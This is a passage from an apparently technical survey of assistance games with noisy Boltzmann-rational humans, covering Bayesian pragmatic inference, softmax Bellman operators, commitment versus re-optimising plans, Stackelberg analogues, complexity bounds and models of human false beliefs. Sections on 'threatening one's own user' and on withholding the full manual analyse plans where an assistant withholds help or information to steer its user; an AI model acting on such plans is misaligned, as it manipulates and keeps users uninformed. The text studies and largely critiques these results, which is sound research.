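The human chooses noisily according to her Q-values (1), and the assistant updates its belief by Bayes' rule (2) and takes the action with the highest expected value at that belief (3). The last equation is the Bellman update. The equations depend on one another, so each backward step has to find a fixed point, where the way the human chooses is consistent with the way the assistant interprets her choices.

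The idea comes from a model of teaching in cognitive science, in which a teacher picks examples that lead the learner to the right belief. Here the human cares only about the shared reward, so she teaches only as far as teaching increases it. The update from Malik and colleagues avoids the circularity because a conditional plan already specifies the robot's response to each of her actions, so her Q-values don't depend on the robot's belief.

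Fisac and colleagues tested their solution on the cooking game with four recipes. They compared it with a literal human paired with an assistant that uses standard inverse reinforcement learning. The table shows the share of games in which each pair made the right dish.

| Human's β | Literal human, standard IRL | Pedagogic human, pragmatic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| 2.5 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
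| 5 | 0.46 | 0.97 |

At β = 2.5 the pedagogic pair does about as well as the literal pair did with a human who never erred (71%). At β = 1 pedagogy hardly helps, because the assistant can hardly pick out the human's signals among her mistakes. All of these humans are programs that follow exactly the rule their assistant expects, so the table shows how much noise hurts performance when the assistant's model of the human is right.

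The fixed point may not be unique. Fisac and colleagues' red and blue buttons allow two codes, which work equally well with a noisy human. If fetching the right object earns 1 and β = 1, she presses the correct button 73% of the time under either code. In a third, worse solution, the assistant always fetches the blue object, whatever she presses. Both buttons are then worth the same to her, so she presses at random, her presses carry no information, and the assistant loses nothing by ignoring them. This solution satisfies all four equations, but the pair succeeds only half the time. Fisac and colleagues assumed that some rule picks out one solution and left finding such a rule to later research.

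Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proposed starting from the literal human. They imagined an assistant that reads her literally and replies with some noise, and worked out what a human would do when facing that assistant. The real assistant then interprets her as that human. In their block-building task, where the shape she wants has a prior probability of 1/4, a literal reading of the side move could never raise that probability above 0.4.

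Suppose each correctly placed block earns 1, each wrong one earns −1, and the imagined assistant has β = 1. The side move is then worth about 1.04 more than the top move if the human wants the first shape, and 0.56 less if she wants the other. A perfectly rational human always acts on that difference, so the side move makes the real assistant certain that she wants the first shape. If the human's β is 5, the side move raises the probability of the first shape to about 86%. If her β is 1, the probability reaches only 40%, no better than with the best literal reading. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove their method optimal only in the limit of perfect rationality, and only for games where signalling does not reduce the human's reward.

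### When a better reply makes things worse

The proof that the original update finds an optimal policy relies on the maximum. Malik and colleagues state no such theorem for the generalised update, and a small calculation shows that the guarantee does not hold for it.

The human chooses between two actions. Action a leads to a total reward of 3. Action b leads to a total reward of 1 if the assistant replies well and 0 if it replies badly. The human is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and knows how the assistant will reply.

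- If the assistant will reply well, she picks b with probability e / (e³ + e), or 11.9%. The team expects 0.881 × 3 + 0.119 × 1 = 2.762.
- If it will reply badly, she picks b with probability 1 / (e³ + 1), or 4.7%. The team expects 0.953 × 3 = 2.858.

The bad reply loses a reward of 1 each time she picks b, but it also makes b look worse, so she picks it less than half as often, which more than makes up for the loss.

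In general, a small increase in the value of one action changes the team's expected total at the rate

P · (1 + β · (value of the action − average value))

where P is the probability that she picks the action and the average is the team's expected total. The rate is negative whenever the action is worth less than the average by more than 1/β. In the example, improving the reply to b lowers the total until b is worth about 1.72. Only when b is worth more than about 2.66 is the team better off than it was with the bad reply.

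In reinforcement learning, this average is called the Boltzmann softmax operator, and it causes problems there too. Asadi and Littman (2016) explain in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning* that repeated Bellman updates converge to a single answer if the operator is a non-expansion, meaning that changing every input by at most some amount never changes the output by more than that amount. The maximum, the mean and ε-greedy choice are all non-expansions, but Boltzmann softmax is not. They found an example with two states and two actions in which value iteration with softmax has two different fixed points and a learning algorithm kept moving back and forth between them. An assistance game with a last round avoids this particular problem because the solver works backwards once and stops, but a game without a last round may not.

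Asadi and Littman recommend an alternative called mellowmax, the logarithm of the average of exp(ωx), divided by ω. It is a non-expansion and never falls when one of its inputs rises. With ω = 1, it gives 2.434 for the good reply and 2.355 for the bad one, so the good reply ranks higher again. But mellowmax equals a Boltzmann human's average reward minus a penalty for how far her choices depart from uniformly random ones, rather than the average reward alone.

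Suppose the human in the example chooses noisily because choosing carefully takes effort, and the team's total subtracts that effort. Then the assistant should reply well after all, because a bad reply makes her concentrate harder on avoiding b. If her errors are simply errors, the bad reply is better. She behaves the same way in both cases, so the assistant cannot learn which total to maximise by watching her choose between a and b.

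Other choice rules give different answers in the same example.

| Her rule | Picks b if the reply is good | Picks b if the reply is bad | Total, good reply | Total, bad reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 0% | 0% | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| ε-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 5% | 5% | 2.90 | 2.85 |
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | 11.9% | 4.7% | 2.76 | 2.86 |
| Threshold of 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| Always the worst | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

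A helpful assistant hurts the threshold human most, because once b is worth 1, it counts as good enough and she picks it half the time.

### What the solver throws away

The exact algorithm discards dominated plans after every backup. In the example, the plan "reply badly after b" is worth 0 and the plan "reply well" is worth 1, so the solver discards the bad reply before it evaluates the human's choice between a and b. By the time it reaches that choice, the plan worth 2.858 is gone and only the plan worth 2.762 is left.

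Discarding dominated plans was safe with a rational human because she changes her mind only if that raises the total. A Boltzmann human may change hers in a way that lowers it. If she kept picking b 4.7% of the time, the better reply would raise the total from 2.858 to 2.905, but she reconsiders and picks b more often, which lowers the total to 2.762. Discarding dominated plans remains safe with an ε-greedy human, because when she reconsiders, she only moves her deliberate choice to a better action.

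With a Boltzmann human, the assistant might look for either of two different plans. One is the best plan to commit to, where the assistant fixes all its replies in advance and carries them out even if it would later prefer something else. The other is the best plan for an assistant that re-optimises, choosing whatever is best given its current belief each time it acts. With a rational human, both plans earn the same reward.

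The exact algorithm with discarding is not guaranteed to find either of them. Suppose the example has a second dish, and the human wants a sandwich with probability 0.9 and soup with probability 0.1. Action a still earns 3 in both cases. After b, the assistant has three replies: a sandwich reply that earns 1 if she wants a sandwich and 0 if she wants soup, a soup reply that earns 0 if she wants a sandwich and 1 if she wants soup, and a useless reply that earns 0 in both cases. The solver discards the useless reply but keeps the other two, since each is best at some belief. It then compares them at the start of the game, where the sandwich reply is worth 0.9 × 2.762 + 0.1 × 2.858 = 2.771 and the soup reply is worth 0.9 × 2.858 + 0.1 × 2.762 = 2.848, so it picks the soup reply. But if she does choose b, the probability that she wants a sandwich is still 78%, so the assistant's planned reply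 is probably wrong.

| Method | One dish | Two dishes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, discarding nothing (best commitment) | 2.858 | 2.858 |
| Exact, discarding dominated plans | 2.762 | 2.848 |
| Re-optimising at each belief | 2.762 | 2.771 |

Fisac and colleagues' method belongs in the last row because their third equation maximises again at every belief. The adapted POMCP belongs there too, because it searches for the assistant's best action at each point in its search tree, including just after b. The adapted PBVI chooses its reply to b by the reward that follows b, without accounting for the reply's effect on how often she picks a. In both examples, it therefore chooses the same replies as an assistant that re-optimises. Only the exact method that discards no plans finds the best commitment, but the number of plans makes it infeasible beyond two or three rounds.

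The exact algorithm, as Malik and colleagues print it, returns only the assistant's first action. If the assistant solves the game again after each move, it will reply well to b even if the original plan contained a poor reply. The human's Q-values in that plan would then be wrong, because they assume a reply the assistant won't make.

How much this matters depends on β. At β = 5, the advantage of the bad reply in the one-dish example shrinks from 0.096 to about 0.0001. When the human chooses between two actions, her expected loss from errors is largest if the actions differ in value by about 1.28/β. Even then she loses only 0.28/β, so the assistant can gain no more than that by making the inferior action worse. *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator* (2018) also reports that softmax approaches the maximum quickly as β grows, faster than mellowmax does. For a human who rarely errs, the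 gap therefore matters mostly in theory, though small losses can add up over many rounds.

### Leaders and followers

Game theorists have studied the same gap in Stackelberg games, where a leader commits to a strategy and a follower observes it and responds. They call a follower who makes mistakes, but makes worse ones less often, a quantal responder, and they usually model one with the Boltzmann rule.

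*Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (Milec, Černý et al., 2020) defines two solutions for games with a rational leader and a quantal follower. In a quantal Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader picks the strategy that earns the most once the follower has responded to it. In a quantal Nash equilibrium, the leader's strategy is a best response to the follower's resulting behavior. The bad reply to b is part of the quantal Stackelberg equilibrium, and the good reply is part of the quantal Nash equilibrium.

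When both players are rational and have opposite interests, the two solutions give the leader the same value. Milec and colleagues showed that the solutions differ even in these games when the follower is quantal, and that the best commitment may use an action that is worse than some other action whatever the follower does. The bad reply is such an action. In their experiments, the commitment strategies they computed earned the most against quantal followers, but the method was too slow for even moderately sized games. Both solutions are hard to compute in general.

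Those opponents want the leader to lose, but Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, showed that the gap remains when both players share a reward. In their game, the assistant commits to a policy at the start of each episode, and the human, who alone knows the reward, responds to it. If she responds perfectly, the assistant can play its half of the best joint policy. If she instead chooses each action with probability proportional to any strictly increasing function of its value, there may be no policy that is best from every state. Dynamic programming needs such a policy, because it builds the solution for early states out of the solutions for later ones.

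Their proof has the same structure as the example with a and b. Committing to the bad reply is best at the start and worst once she has picked b. They show that for any positive value of the good reply, committing to the bad one is better if a is valuable enough. With β = 1 and a good reply worth 1, a must be worth more than about 1.84.

Kleine Büning and colleagues also prove that an ε-greedy human can cause the problem if she plans as if she will never slip. Suppose ε is 0.1, so that with two actions she takes the wrong one 5% of the time. She can take a safe reward of 1 or move to a state where the right action earns 2 and the wrong one loses 36. She values that state at 2 and heads for it, but her slips reduce its expected value to 0.1. The assistant does better by committing to make the state worthless, so that she chooses the safe reward. Counting slips in her first choice, this raises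 the expected total reward from 0.145 to 0.95. The result is consistent with the table above because the generalised update describes a human who foresees her own slips, and she would avoid the dangerous state without help.

Because they could not compute an exact solution, Kleine Büning and colleagues wrote approximate algorithms that keep two sets of values, one for what the human expects and one for what will happen given her errors. They tested the algorithms in randomly generated problems and in a maze where the assistant unlocks doors and the human steers a cart towards rewards. An assistant that allowed for her errors collected more reward than one that played its half of the best joint policy. The advantage grew as she became noisier and almost vanished at β = 20.

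Only some results from security games carry over to assistance games. Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026) proved in *Beyond Best Response* that a best commitment against a Boltzmann follower always exists, because her response changes smoothly with the leader's strategy. They also proved that, under a mild condition, the value of that commitment approaches the value against a perfectly rational follower as her noise disappears. But in their game the defender does worst against a moderately noisy attacker, since a very noisy one is a weak opponent. In an assistance game with a single decision, where both players share a reward, less noise always helps.

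Rahman and colleagues attribute another loss to ties, because attacks on two targets that look equally good to an attacker can harm the defender by very different amounts. This loss does not arise in an assistance game, where two actions that are equally good for the human are equally good for the assistant.

The requirement to know π_H also has a counterpart here. In *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (2025), the leader can work out its best strategy only if it knows both the follower's cost function and her degree of rationality. An assistant starts with less information than that leader because, by design, it does not know θ.

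### Threatening one's own user

A natural objection is that nobody should want the plan worth 2.858, because it amounts to a threat. When the user slips, the assistant could still rescue part of the result, but it withholds that help to discourage slips.

The threat is also hard to believe. After b, a good reply gives both players 1 and a bad one gives both 0, so an assistant that is still trying to help will reply well, and the user can work that out. *Computation of Stackelberg Equilibria of Finite Sequential Games* (2015) states the general condition that a leader must be able to commit to a strategy and unable to undo it once announced. An assistant that replans after every move cannot commit in this way.

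A threat that the user doesn't believe is worse than no threat. If she expects the good reply, she picks b 11.9% of the time, and if the assistant then replies badly, the team gets only 0.881 × 3 = 2.642 on average. The threat gains 0.096 when she believes it and loses 0.119 when she doesn't, so she has to believe it more than about 55% of the time for it to help. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) finds a related problem in games with rational followers, where the best commitment usually fails if the follower is even slightly unsure of it. That result depends on the follower switching abruptly from one response to another. A Boltzmann human doesn't do this, but she still has to know about the threat for it to work.

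She also has to respond to the stakes as the Boltzmann rule predicts. If she slips at a fixed rate, because her hand shakes or the labels look alike, the bad reply only lowers her reward. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues note that when the human's policy doesn't react to the assistant's plan, the best assistant takes the action with the highest expected reward after each thing she does.

I think these objections are strong enough to make the re-optimised plan the better goal for an assistant.

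Once the human is noisy, "optimal" also has to mean something different, namely the best result for an assistant that will always do its best from the current moment on. The exact algorithm does not guarantee that result, since in the two-dish example it settled on a reply that was probably wrong.

Not every commitment is a threat. For example, a designer may decide in advance that a machine won't start while its guard is open, even when starting it would get the job done, and the machine's users know about this rule.

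An assistant can also influence a noisy human before she chooses, instead of acting afterward. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) gives the example of a user who must run a command with one of two flags. The worse flag is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The assistant can show her the full manual, which lists the exact values, or a short summary, which identifies only the better flag.

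A rational user earns 4 on average with either page. A Boltzmann user with β = 1 who reads the summary chooses between an expected 4 and 0, rarely errs, and earns about 3.93. With the manual, she sometimes faces a choice between 1 and 0, gets that choice wrong 27% of the time, and earns about 3.86 overall. The assistant therefore does better by withholding the details, and for every value of β there is some game in which the best assistant interferes with what the user sees. An assistant that re-optimises at every step would do the same, so the point about credibility does not rule this out. The model's shared reward does not capture whether users would want their assistant to keep information from them.

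## How hard assistance games are to solve, with and without a rational human

Replacing the rational human with a Boltzmann one costs the solver its guarantee of an optimal plan but adds almost no work to each backup. Whether the game then counts as tractable depends on the meaning of the word, and researchers use it for several different things:

- An algorithm runs in polynomial time in the worst case, so that its running time on every input is at most some fixed power of the input's size.
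- An algorithm is exponentially faster than an older one, as the 2018 update is, although it may still take exponential time.
- A fast algorithm always earns at least some fixed share of the best possible reward.
- An algorithm does well on the problems people have tried, as AssistanceZero did for Laidlaw and colleagues in a game with about 10^400 possible goals.

An algorithm can be tractable in one of these senses and hopeless in another.

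### One planner or two

Complexity theory sorts problems into classes by the resources their hardest cases need. P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and NP contains the problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. PSPACE contains the problems that need only polynomial memory, however long they take. In NEXP, checking a proposed solution may take exponential time, and the solution may be exponentially long. Each class includes the ones before it. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class has an efficient translation into it, and complete if it also belongs to the class.

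Most researchers believe that P differs from PSPACE, but nobody has proved it. PSPACE-hard problems are therefore only apparently intractable, as Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2011) explain in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. NEXP-hard problems are provably intractable, because P and NEXP are known to differ.

*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) placed teams of agents on this scale, alongside older results for a single agent. All these results assume that the number of rounds is limited in advance.

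| Who plans | Complexity | Time in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| One agent that sees everything | P-complete | Polynomial |
| One agent with a hidden state (POMDP) | PSPACE-complete | Exponential, with known exact methods |
| Two or more agents that see different things | NEXP-complete | Provably more than polynomial, probably doubly exponential |

Their proof for teams uses a tiling puzzle, in which square tiles must fill a large grid and only certain tiles may be neighbours. The environment shows each of two agents a random position in the grid, and each names a tile for its position without knowing what the other saw. If the positions are neighbours, the two tiles must be allowed next to each other. The agents can be sure of passing only if they agreed beforehand on a valid tiling of the whole grid. Describing a position takes very few bits, so a small planning problem can encode an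 enormous grid.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that the coordinator's hidden state in an assistance game contains only the world state and θ, whereas in a general team problem it also includes everything each agent has observed. An algorithm can try the coordinator's decision rules one at a time and keep only the best value so far, so polynomial memory is enough. An assistance game with a limited number of rounds is therefore in PSPACE, along with ordinary POMDPs.

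That is an improvement on NEXP, but the problem is still hard. Settling for a good plan instead of the best one doesn't help in general either. Lusena and colleagues proved that unless P = PSPACE, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a fixed share of the optimal reward in every POMDP. They also stressed that existing algorithms are fast and close to optimal on many POMDPs.

### Six dishes and two buttons

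Long games are hard partly because plans branch at every round. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved that games with a single round are hard too, even if the human is perfectly rational and knows exactly what the assistant will do.

Suppose a user wants one of six dishes, numbered 1 to 6 and equally likely. She presses one of two buttons, which only send a signal. The assistant sees which one she pressed and brings her one of three boxes of ingredients. The left box suits dishes 1, 2 and 3, the middle box suits 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the right box suits 4, 5 and 6. Both players earn 1 if the box suits her dish and 0 if it doesn't.

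The assistant's policy assigns a box to each button. A rational user presses a button that brings a suitable box whenever there is one, so the user and assistant succeed for every dish that either box suits.

| Boxes assigned to the buttons | Dishes served | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Left and middle | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5/6 |
| Middle and right | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 5/6 |
| Left and right | All six | 1 |

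Choosing the boxes is an instance of maximum coverage, the problem of picking k sets from a collection so that together they contain as many elements as possible. Any maximum coverage problem can be turned into an assistance game in the same way. The elements become possible values of θ, the sets become assistant actions, and k becomes the number of human actions. So an algorithm that solved every one-round assistance game would also solve every maximum coverage problem. Three boxes are easy to check by hand, but with 100 boxes and 20 buttons there are about 5 × 10²⁰ selections.

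Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm for maximum coverage can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best coverage. The same limit applies to assistance games. Random policies don't avoid this limit, because for any human policy, a short calculation finds a deterministic best reply for the assistant, which again amounts to a choice of k boxes.

The user in this example makes no mistakes. The hard part is deciding which dishes should share a button. If she had six buttons, each dish could have its own, and the best policy would be obvious.

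### The 63% guarantee

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also showed that a polynomial-time algorithm can reach the 63% limit. They represent an assistant policy as a set of (human action, assistant reply) pairs, with at most one reply per human action. For a given θ, a rational human uses the pair with the highest reward, so the value of the set is the highest reward among its pairs.

This value is monotone, meaning that adding a pair never lowers it, and submodular, meaning that a pair never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set contained in it. In the example, the left box adds three dishes if no other box is assigned to a button, but only dish 1 if the middle box already is.

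The simplest way to use these properties is to keep adding whatever helps most. In this example, the middle box comes first because it suits four dishes, followed by either of the others. The result is 5/6, which is below the optimum but well above 63%. The paper's algorithm instead starts by giving each pair a weight between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into one that standard optimisation methods can solve. It then randomly rounds the weights to a single reply for each human action, keeping at least 63% of the value on average.

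### Learning to play together

So far a single planner has chosen both policies. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues next had the human and the assistant learn separately over T rounds, where θ may change between rounds. The human sees the current θ before she acts. The assistant sees her action, responds, and then sees the reward. The reward gives the assistant a second source of information, one that the 2018 planning methods don't use.

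They measure success by regret, the amount by which the two players' total reward falls short of 63% of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. Over T rounds, their algorithms keep regret to the order of T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks slowly, and halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds.

The assistant's algorithm is simple. For each human action, it runs a separate copy of a standard learning method that tries replies and favours those that have earned the most lately. Most of the work falls to the human. In every round, she has to:

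1. take all the past values of θ and run the algorithm that plans for both players;
2. read off a policy for herself and one for the assistant;
3. play her own half, even if the assistant hasn't learned its half yet.

With ten actions per player, the human tracks weights for 100 pairs of actions and has to know what each pair would have earned under every past θ. A computer could easily do this in polynomial time, but it is not a plausible account of how a person behaves. An ordinarily rational human would also choose the best action given how the assistant behaves now, whereas this one sticks to her half of a computed plan and waits for the assistant to catch up. So the theorem is best read as a result about two cooperating programs.

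If the two players share a code, regret over T rounds falls to the order of T^(1/2), so halving the average regret per round takes only four times as many rounds. Before play begins, they agree on a random string of human actions and a way to encode assistant policies as human actions. Whenever the human's algorithm switches plans, she performs the string as a marker and then spells out the assistant's new policy. With ten actions each and a million rounds, the marker takes 12 rounds and the policy another 10, and she must use all 22 for signalling regardless of what she wants at the time.

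The growth rate of the bounds matters more than their size. With ten actions per player and the unstated constants set to 1, the T^(3/4) bound is larger than the benchmark until about 10¹⁵ rounds, and the T^(1/2) bound until about 10¹⁰. The algorithms may do far better in practice, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that the dependence on the number of actions may be loose. Their bounds also require the sequence of preferences to be fixed before play begins. They proved that if preferences can react to the players' past actions, the players may fall short of the best fixed pair by a constant amount per round forever. They left open the case closest to the original game, a long interaction in which θ stays the same.

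### A human who ignores the assistant's plan

Now suppose the user presses the first button for odd-numbered dishes and the second for even-numbered ones, whatever the assistant does. After the first button, she must want dish 1, 3 or 5. The left and middle boxes each suit two of these and the right box suits one, so the assistant brings the left or the middle. After the second button, the middle and right boxes each suit two of dishes 2, 4 and 6, so it brings one of those. The assistant finds an optimal plan for this user by comparing three boxes for each of two buttons.

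In general, the assistant can find the best reply to each human action separately, so the work is proportional to |A_H| × |A_R| × |Θ|. This is true whether the human's fixed policy is sensible, random or perverse. The literal human from the first section can be perfectly rational at her own task and still be easy to plan for.

The result can be poor, though. The odd-and-even user gets a suitable box only two thirds of the time, while a user who adapts to the best plan always gets one.

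Over many rounds, a fixed human policy turns the game into an ordinary POMDP, which can be as hard to solve as any other. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) proved that such games are PSPACE-complete even if the world itself contains no randomness. In the proof, the human and the assistant take turns setting variables to true or false, and the human sets hers by flipping a coin. Her hidden goal is one of several clauses, such as "the first variable is true or the fourth is false", and the pair earns 1 if that clause is true at the end. The assistant can be certain of success only if it has a strategy that makes every clause true however the coins fall. Deciding whether such a strategy exists is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

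Fern and colleagues called these games pathological because the human's actions reveal almost nothing about her goal until it is too late to help. They also studied a more favorable kind, in which the assistant offers help before each of her actions, she accepts any offer that suits her goal, and a bad offer does no harm. Finding the best policy is still PSPACE-complete, but a simple rule comes close to optimal. The assistant considers the goals that her actions haven't ruled out and makes the offer that suits the largest share of them, weighted by their prior probabilities. Each rejection at least halves the total probability of the goals that remain, so with 1,000 equally likely goals, she rejects at most about ten offers before the assistant has found her goal, however long the task is.

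### A human who responds with errors

A Boltzmann human also adapts to the assistant's plan, but the value of a set of options is an average over her choices instead of the maximum, so the proof of the 63% guarantee no longer holds.

Suppose she has a single option worth 3. A rational human would ignore an added option worth 0. With β = 1, adding it lowers the expected total from 3 to the 2.858 calculated earlier, so the value is no longer monotone. Adding a second option worth 0 lowers the total again, to 2.728. Submodularity fails too, because the same addition lowers the total by 0.142 the first time but by only 0.129 when the set is larger.

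A guarantee may still be possible, but it would need a different proof. The problem can still be hard when the human is noisy. In the button game with 100 buttons and β = 20, if one of the buttons brings a suitable box, she misses it with a probability of less than one in a million, so planning for her is practically the same coverage problem as before. With β = 0, however, planning for her is trivial because her policy is fixed: she presses buttons at random whatever the assistant does.

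Results on related problems suggest that noisy choosers can be even harder to plan for than rational ones. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets*, De Toni, Okati and colleagues (2024) studied a system that helps an expert classify something, such as a medical image, by narrowing down the possible labels. The expert then picks one of the remaining labels with a probability proportional to its weight, which has the same form as Boltzmann choice. In one of their examples with three labels, the expert is right 40% of the time if the system shows only the first label, 34% if it shows the first two, and 44% if it shows all three. They proved that unless P = NP, the share of the best accuracy that a fast algorithm can guarantee falls almost in inverse proportion to the number of labels.

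The hardness result doesn't carry over directly, because the expert doesn't know the right answer, the weights can be almost anything, and the system can remove options, which an assistant in the button game can't do. In simulations, a simple greedy method found sets close to the best.

Research on games between a leader and a noisy follower also suggests that the problem is hard. Milec and colleagues proved that computing the leader's best commitment against a Boltzmann follower is NP-hard in games with several moves, even if the two players have exactly opposite interests. For general one-shot games, *Responding to Promises* (2024) reports that nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm, even for a single noisy follower. Players in an assistance game share a reward, which might make their problem easier, but I know of no proof that it does.

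These cases suggest that the difficulty of the one-round game depends less on how rational the human is than on how much she responds to the assistant's plan. Planning is easy if she ignores the plan, whether she is perfectly rational or acts at random, but hard if she adapts to it, with or without occasional mistakes. Her adaptability also makes the better results possible, as the two-button example shows.

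### One round of best responses

The button game is hard because six dishes must share two buttons. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac looked at games where every goal can have its own signal. In their method, described earlier, the real assistant interprets the human as if she were facing an imagined assistant that reads her literally. To reduce computation, the method assumes that all uncertainty about θ disappears after the current round, so it can value each action using a simpler problem in which both players know the goal.

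That assumption is usually too optimistic, but it holds exactly in what they call action-separable games, which meet two conditions:

- No action that is best for one goal against the imagined assistant is also best for another.
- Signalling is free, so the pair can still earn as much as if the assistant had known the goal all along.

If both players are perfectly rational, the human's first action reveals her goal, and they then play as a fully informed team. No pair of policies can do better, so one round of reasoning yields an optimal solution to the whole game, however long it is. After solving the fully informed problem, the algorithm needs extra computation proportional to |Θ| × |A_H| × |A_R|. It also checks both conditions and reports when either fails.

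Many games fail these conditions. The six-dish game fails the first because there aren't enough buttons for each dish to have its own. That condition rules out the coverage problem that makes the general case hard. The office-supplies game fails the second because a human who slightly prefers staples has to give up a little of her own output to signal that a mixed batch is best. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac left for future research the games in which several goals share a signal.

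They tested the method on their block-building task by calculation, without human participants. Two blocks are already stacked, the human can add one on the side or on top, and the assistant then adds another. They varied the assistant's initial belief and the human's β, and compared how a literal and a pragmatic assistant interpret the human adding a block on the side. As β grows, the probability the literal assistant assigns to the shape she wants levels off at the maximum given in the first section, while the pragmatic assistant's probability approaches 1. They call the pragmatic assistant corrigible, meaning that the human can correct it, because a perfectly rational human can get either shape as long as the assistant doesn't start out certain.

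The noise in the imagined assistant's replies is essential here. When the prior probability of her shape is below one third, both moves have the same value to her if a literal assistant never errs, so neither would be a signal. If the assistant sometimes errs, moving to the side occasionally helps her, so she has a reason to prefer it.

The designer must choose how much noise to assume in the imagined assistant, and the choice matters when the human isn't perfectly rational. With a prior of 1/4 and a human with β = 5, her move to the side raises the probability of her shape to about 86% if the imagined assistant has β = 1, as calculated earlier. If it has β = 10, it almost never errs, so the two moves differ in value by only 0.036 and her move raises the probability to just 29%.

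A strong prior against her shape is even harder to overcome. If the assistant starts out 99% sure that she wants the other shape, and the imagined assistant again has β = 1, her own β has to be about 270 before a move to the side makes her shape the more likely one. When two options differ by one hundredth of a block's value, a person with that β would choose the better one about 94% of the time.

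## Human errors that a function of true Q-values cannot express

A person can know what she wants, choose carefully and still usually do the wrong thing because she is mistaken about a fact. Suppose a cooker has two switches. The left one turns on the oven and the right one the hob, but she believes it is the other way round. She wants the oven, which is worth 1 to her, while the hob is worth 0, so the true Q-values are 1 for left and 0 for right, and she has them reversed. If she is Boltzmann-rational with respect to the Q-values she believes, she presses the right switch 73% of the time at β = 1 and 99.3% of the time at β = 5.

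An assistant that uses the generalised update computes her Q-values from the real wiring, so at any β it expects her to press the left switch at least half the time when she wants the oven. If it starts with even odds on whether she wants the oven or the hob, assumes β = 5, and sees her press the right switch, it becomes 99.3% sure that she wants the hob. A larger β makes it more certain. It avoids being misled only at β = 0, where it learns nothing from her actions.

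The update also accepts stranger rules, such as always choosing the worst action, which fits her behavior at the cooker but not in the hall. There, she knows that the left switch works the lamp and the right one works the fan. When she wants the lamp, the true Q-values are again 1 and 0, but she presses left, the action with value 1. A function of the Q-values alone must give the same probabilities in both rooms, so no such function describes her.

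### Two sets of values

One repair is to compute a second set of Q-values from her point of view. These determine what she does, and the true ones determine what it earns. Write T̂ for the transition distribution she believes in and α̂ for the value she expects from a plan. Then

Q̂(s, θ, a_H; σ) = Σ_s′ T̂(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) · α̂(s′, θ; v(a_H))

α(s, θ; σ) = R(s, θ) + γ · Σ_a_H π_H(a_H | Q̂(s, θ, ·; σ)) · Q(s, θ, a_H; σ)

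The second line is the generalised update, except that the Q-values inside π_H have hats. A parallel backup with hats throughout produces α̂. Kleine Büning and colleagues keep two sets of values in much the same way for a human who doesn't foresee her own slips.

At the cooker with β = 5, she expects a reward of 0.993 and gets 0.007. Her expectations also affect her choice one round earlier. If she can use a microwave for a guaranteed 0.5, she goes to the cooker instead 92% of the time. Over both rounds, she expects about 0.95 and gets about 0.05.

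Each plan now needs two alpha-vectors, which roughly doubles the work of a backup. A bigger problem is that a solver that discards dominated plans may miss the best one, as it may with a Boltzmann human. The reason here is that a truly better replacement can look different to the human and change what she does beforehand. Discarding a dominated plan is still safe if she expects exactly the same value from its replacement in every state, but few pairs of plans meet this condition.

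This repair works if the planner has an accurate model of the human's errors and those errors depend only on θ and on what the assistant can observe. If they depend on what she remembers or how hard she is thinking, the planner must treat that as a hidden variable alongside θ and maintain a belief over both.

### Wrong about how things work

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, modelled a user who plays nearly optimally, but for a game with different physics. She picks action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(Q̂(s, a)), where

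Q̂(s, a) = Σ_s′ T̂(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γ · log Σ_a′ exp Q̂(s′, a′)]

To estimate T̂, they watch her perform tasks whose rewards they already know, then search for the physics under which her actions would have been most likely. One task is not enough, because if she only ever steers towards one flag, a T̂ in which every action leads to that flag explains her actions perfectly. Watching her steer towards several different flags rules out this T̂.

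They tested the method on twelve people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. The players crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity, and the physics that best explained their play ran slower than the real game. For each command, the assistant then computed where the craft would have gone under the player's inferred physics and fired whichever thruster would take it there in the real game. It did not need the player's intended landing spot as input. With the assistant, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

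Only twelve people played, and the fitted physics had at most seven adjustable parameters, but the study does test a cognitive model of error by using it to help real people. An assistant based on a noise model, in which the crashes are random slips, might have smoothed the player's commands, whereas this one made the craft behave as the player expected.

For a planner that knows T̂, this model needs only the second alpha-vector. If the planner has five candidates for T̂, the correct one is a hidden variable with five values.

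People also hold false beliefs about particular facts and correct them when they see evidence. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015), a simulated walker takes a roundabout route to a vegetarian cafe. She might have wanted noodles and not known that the noodle shop was closed. The model gives her a probability distribution over the state of the world, which she updates by Bayes' rule as she walks. A planner would have to track that distribution too, because she may choose differently on the same street before and after seeing that the shop is closed.

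### The doughnut shop on the way

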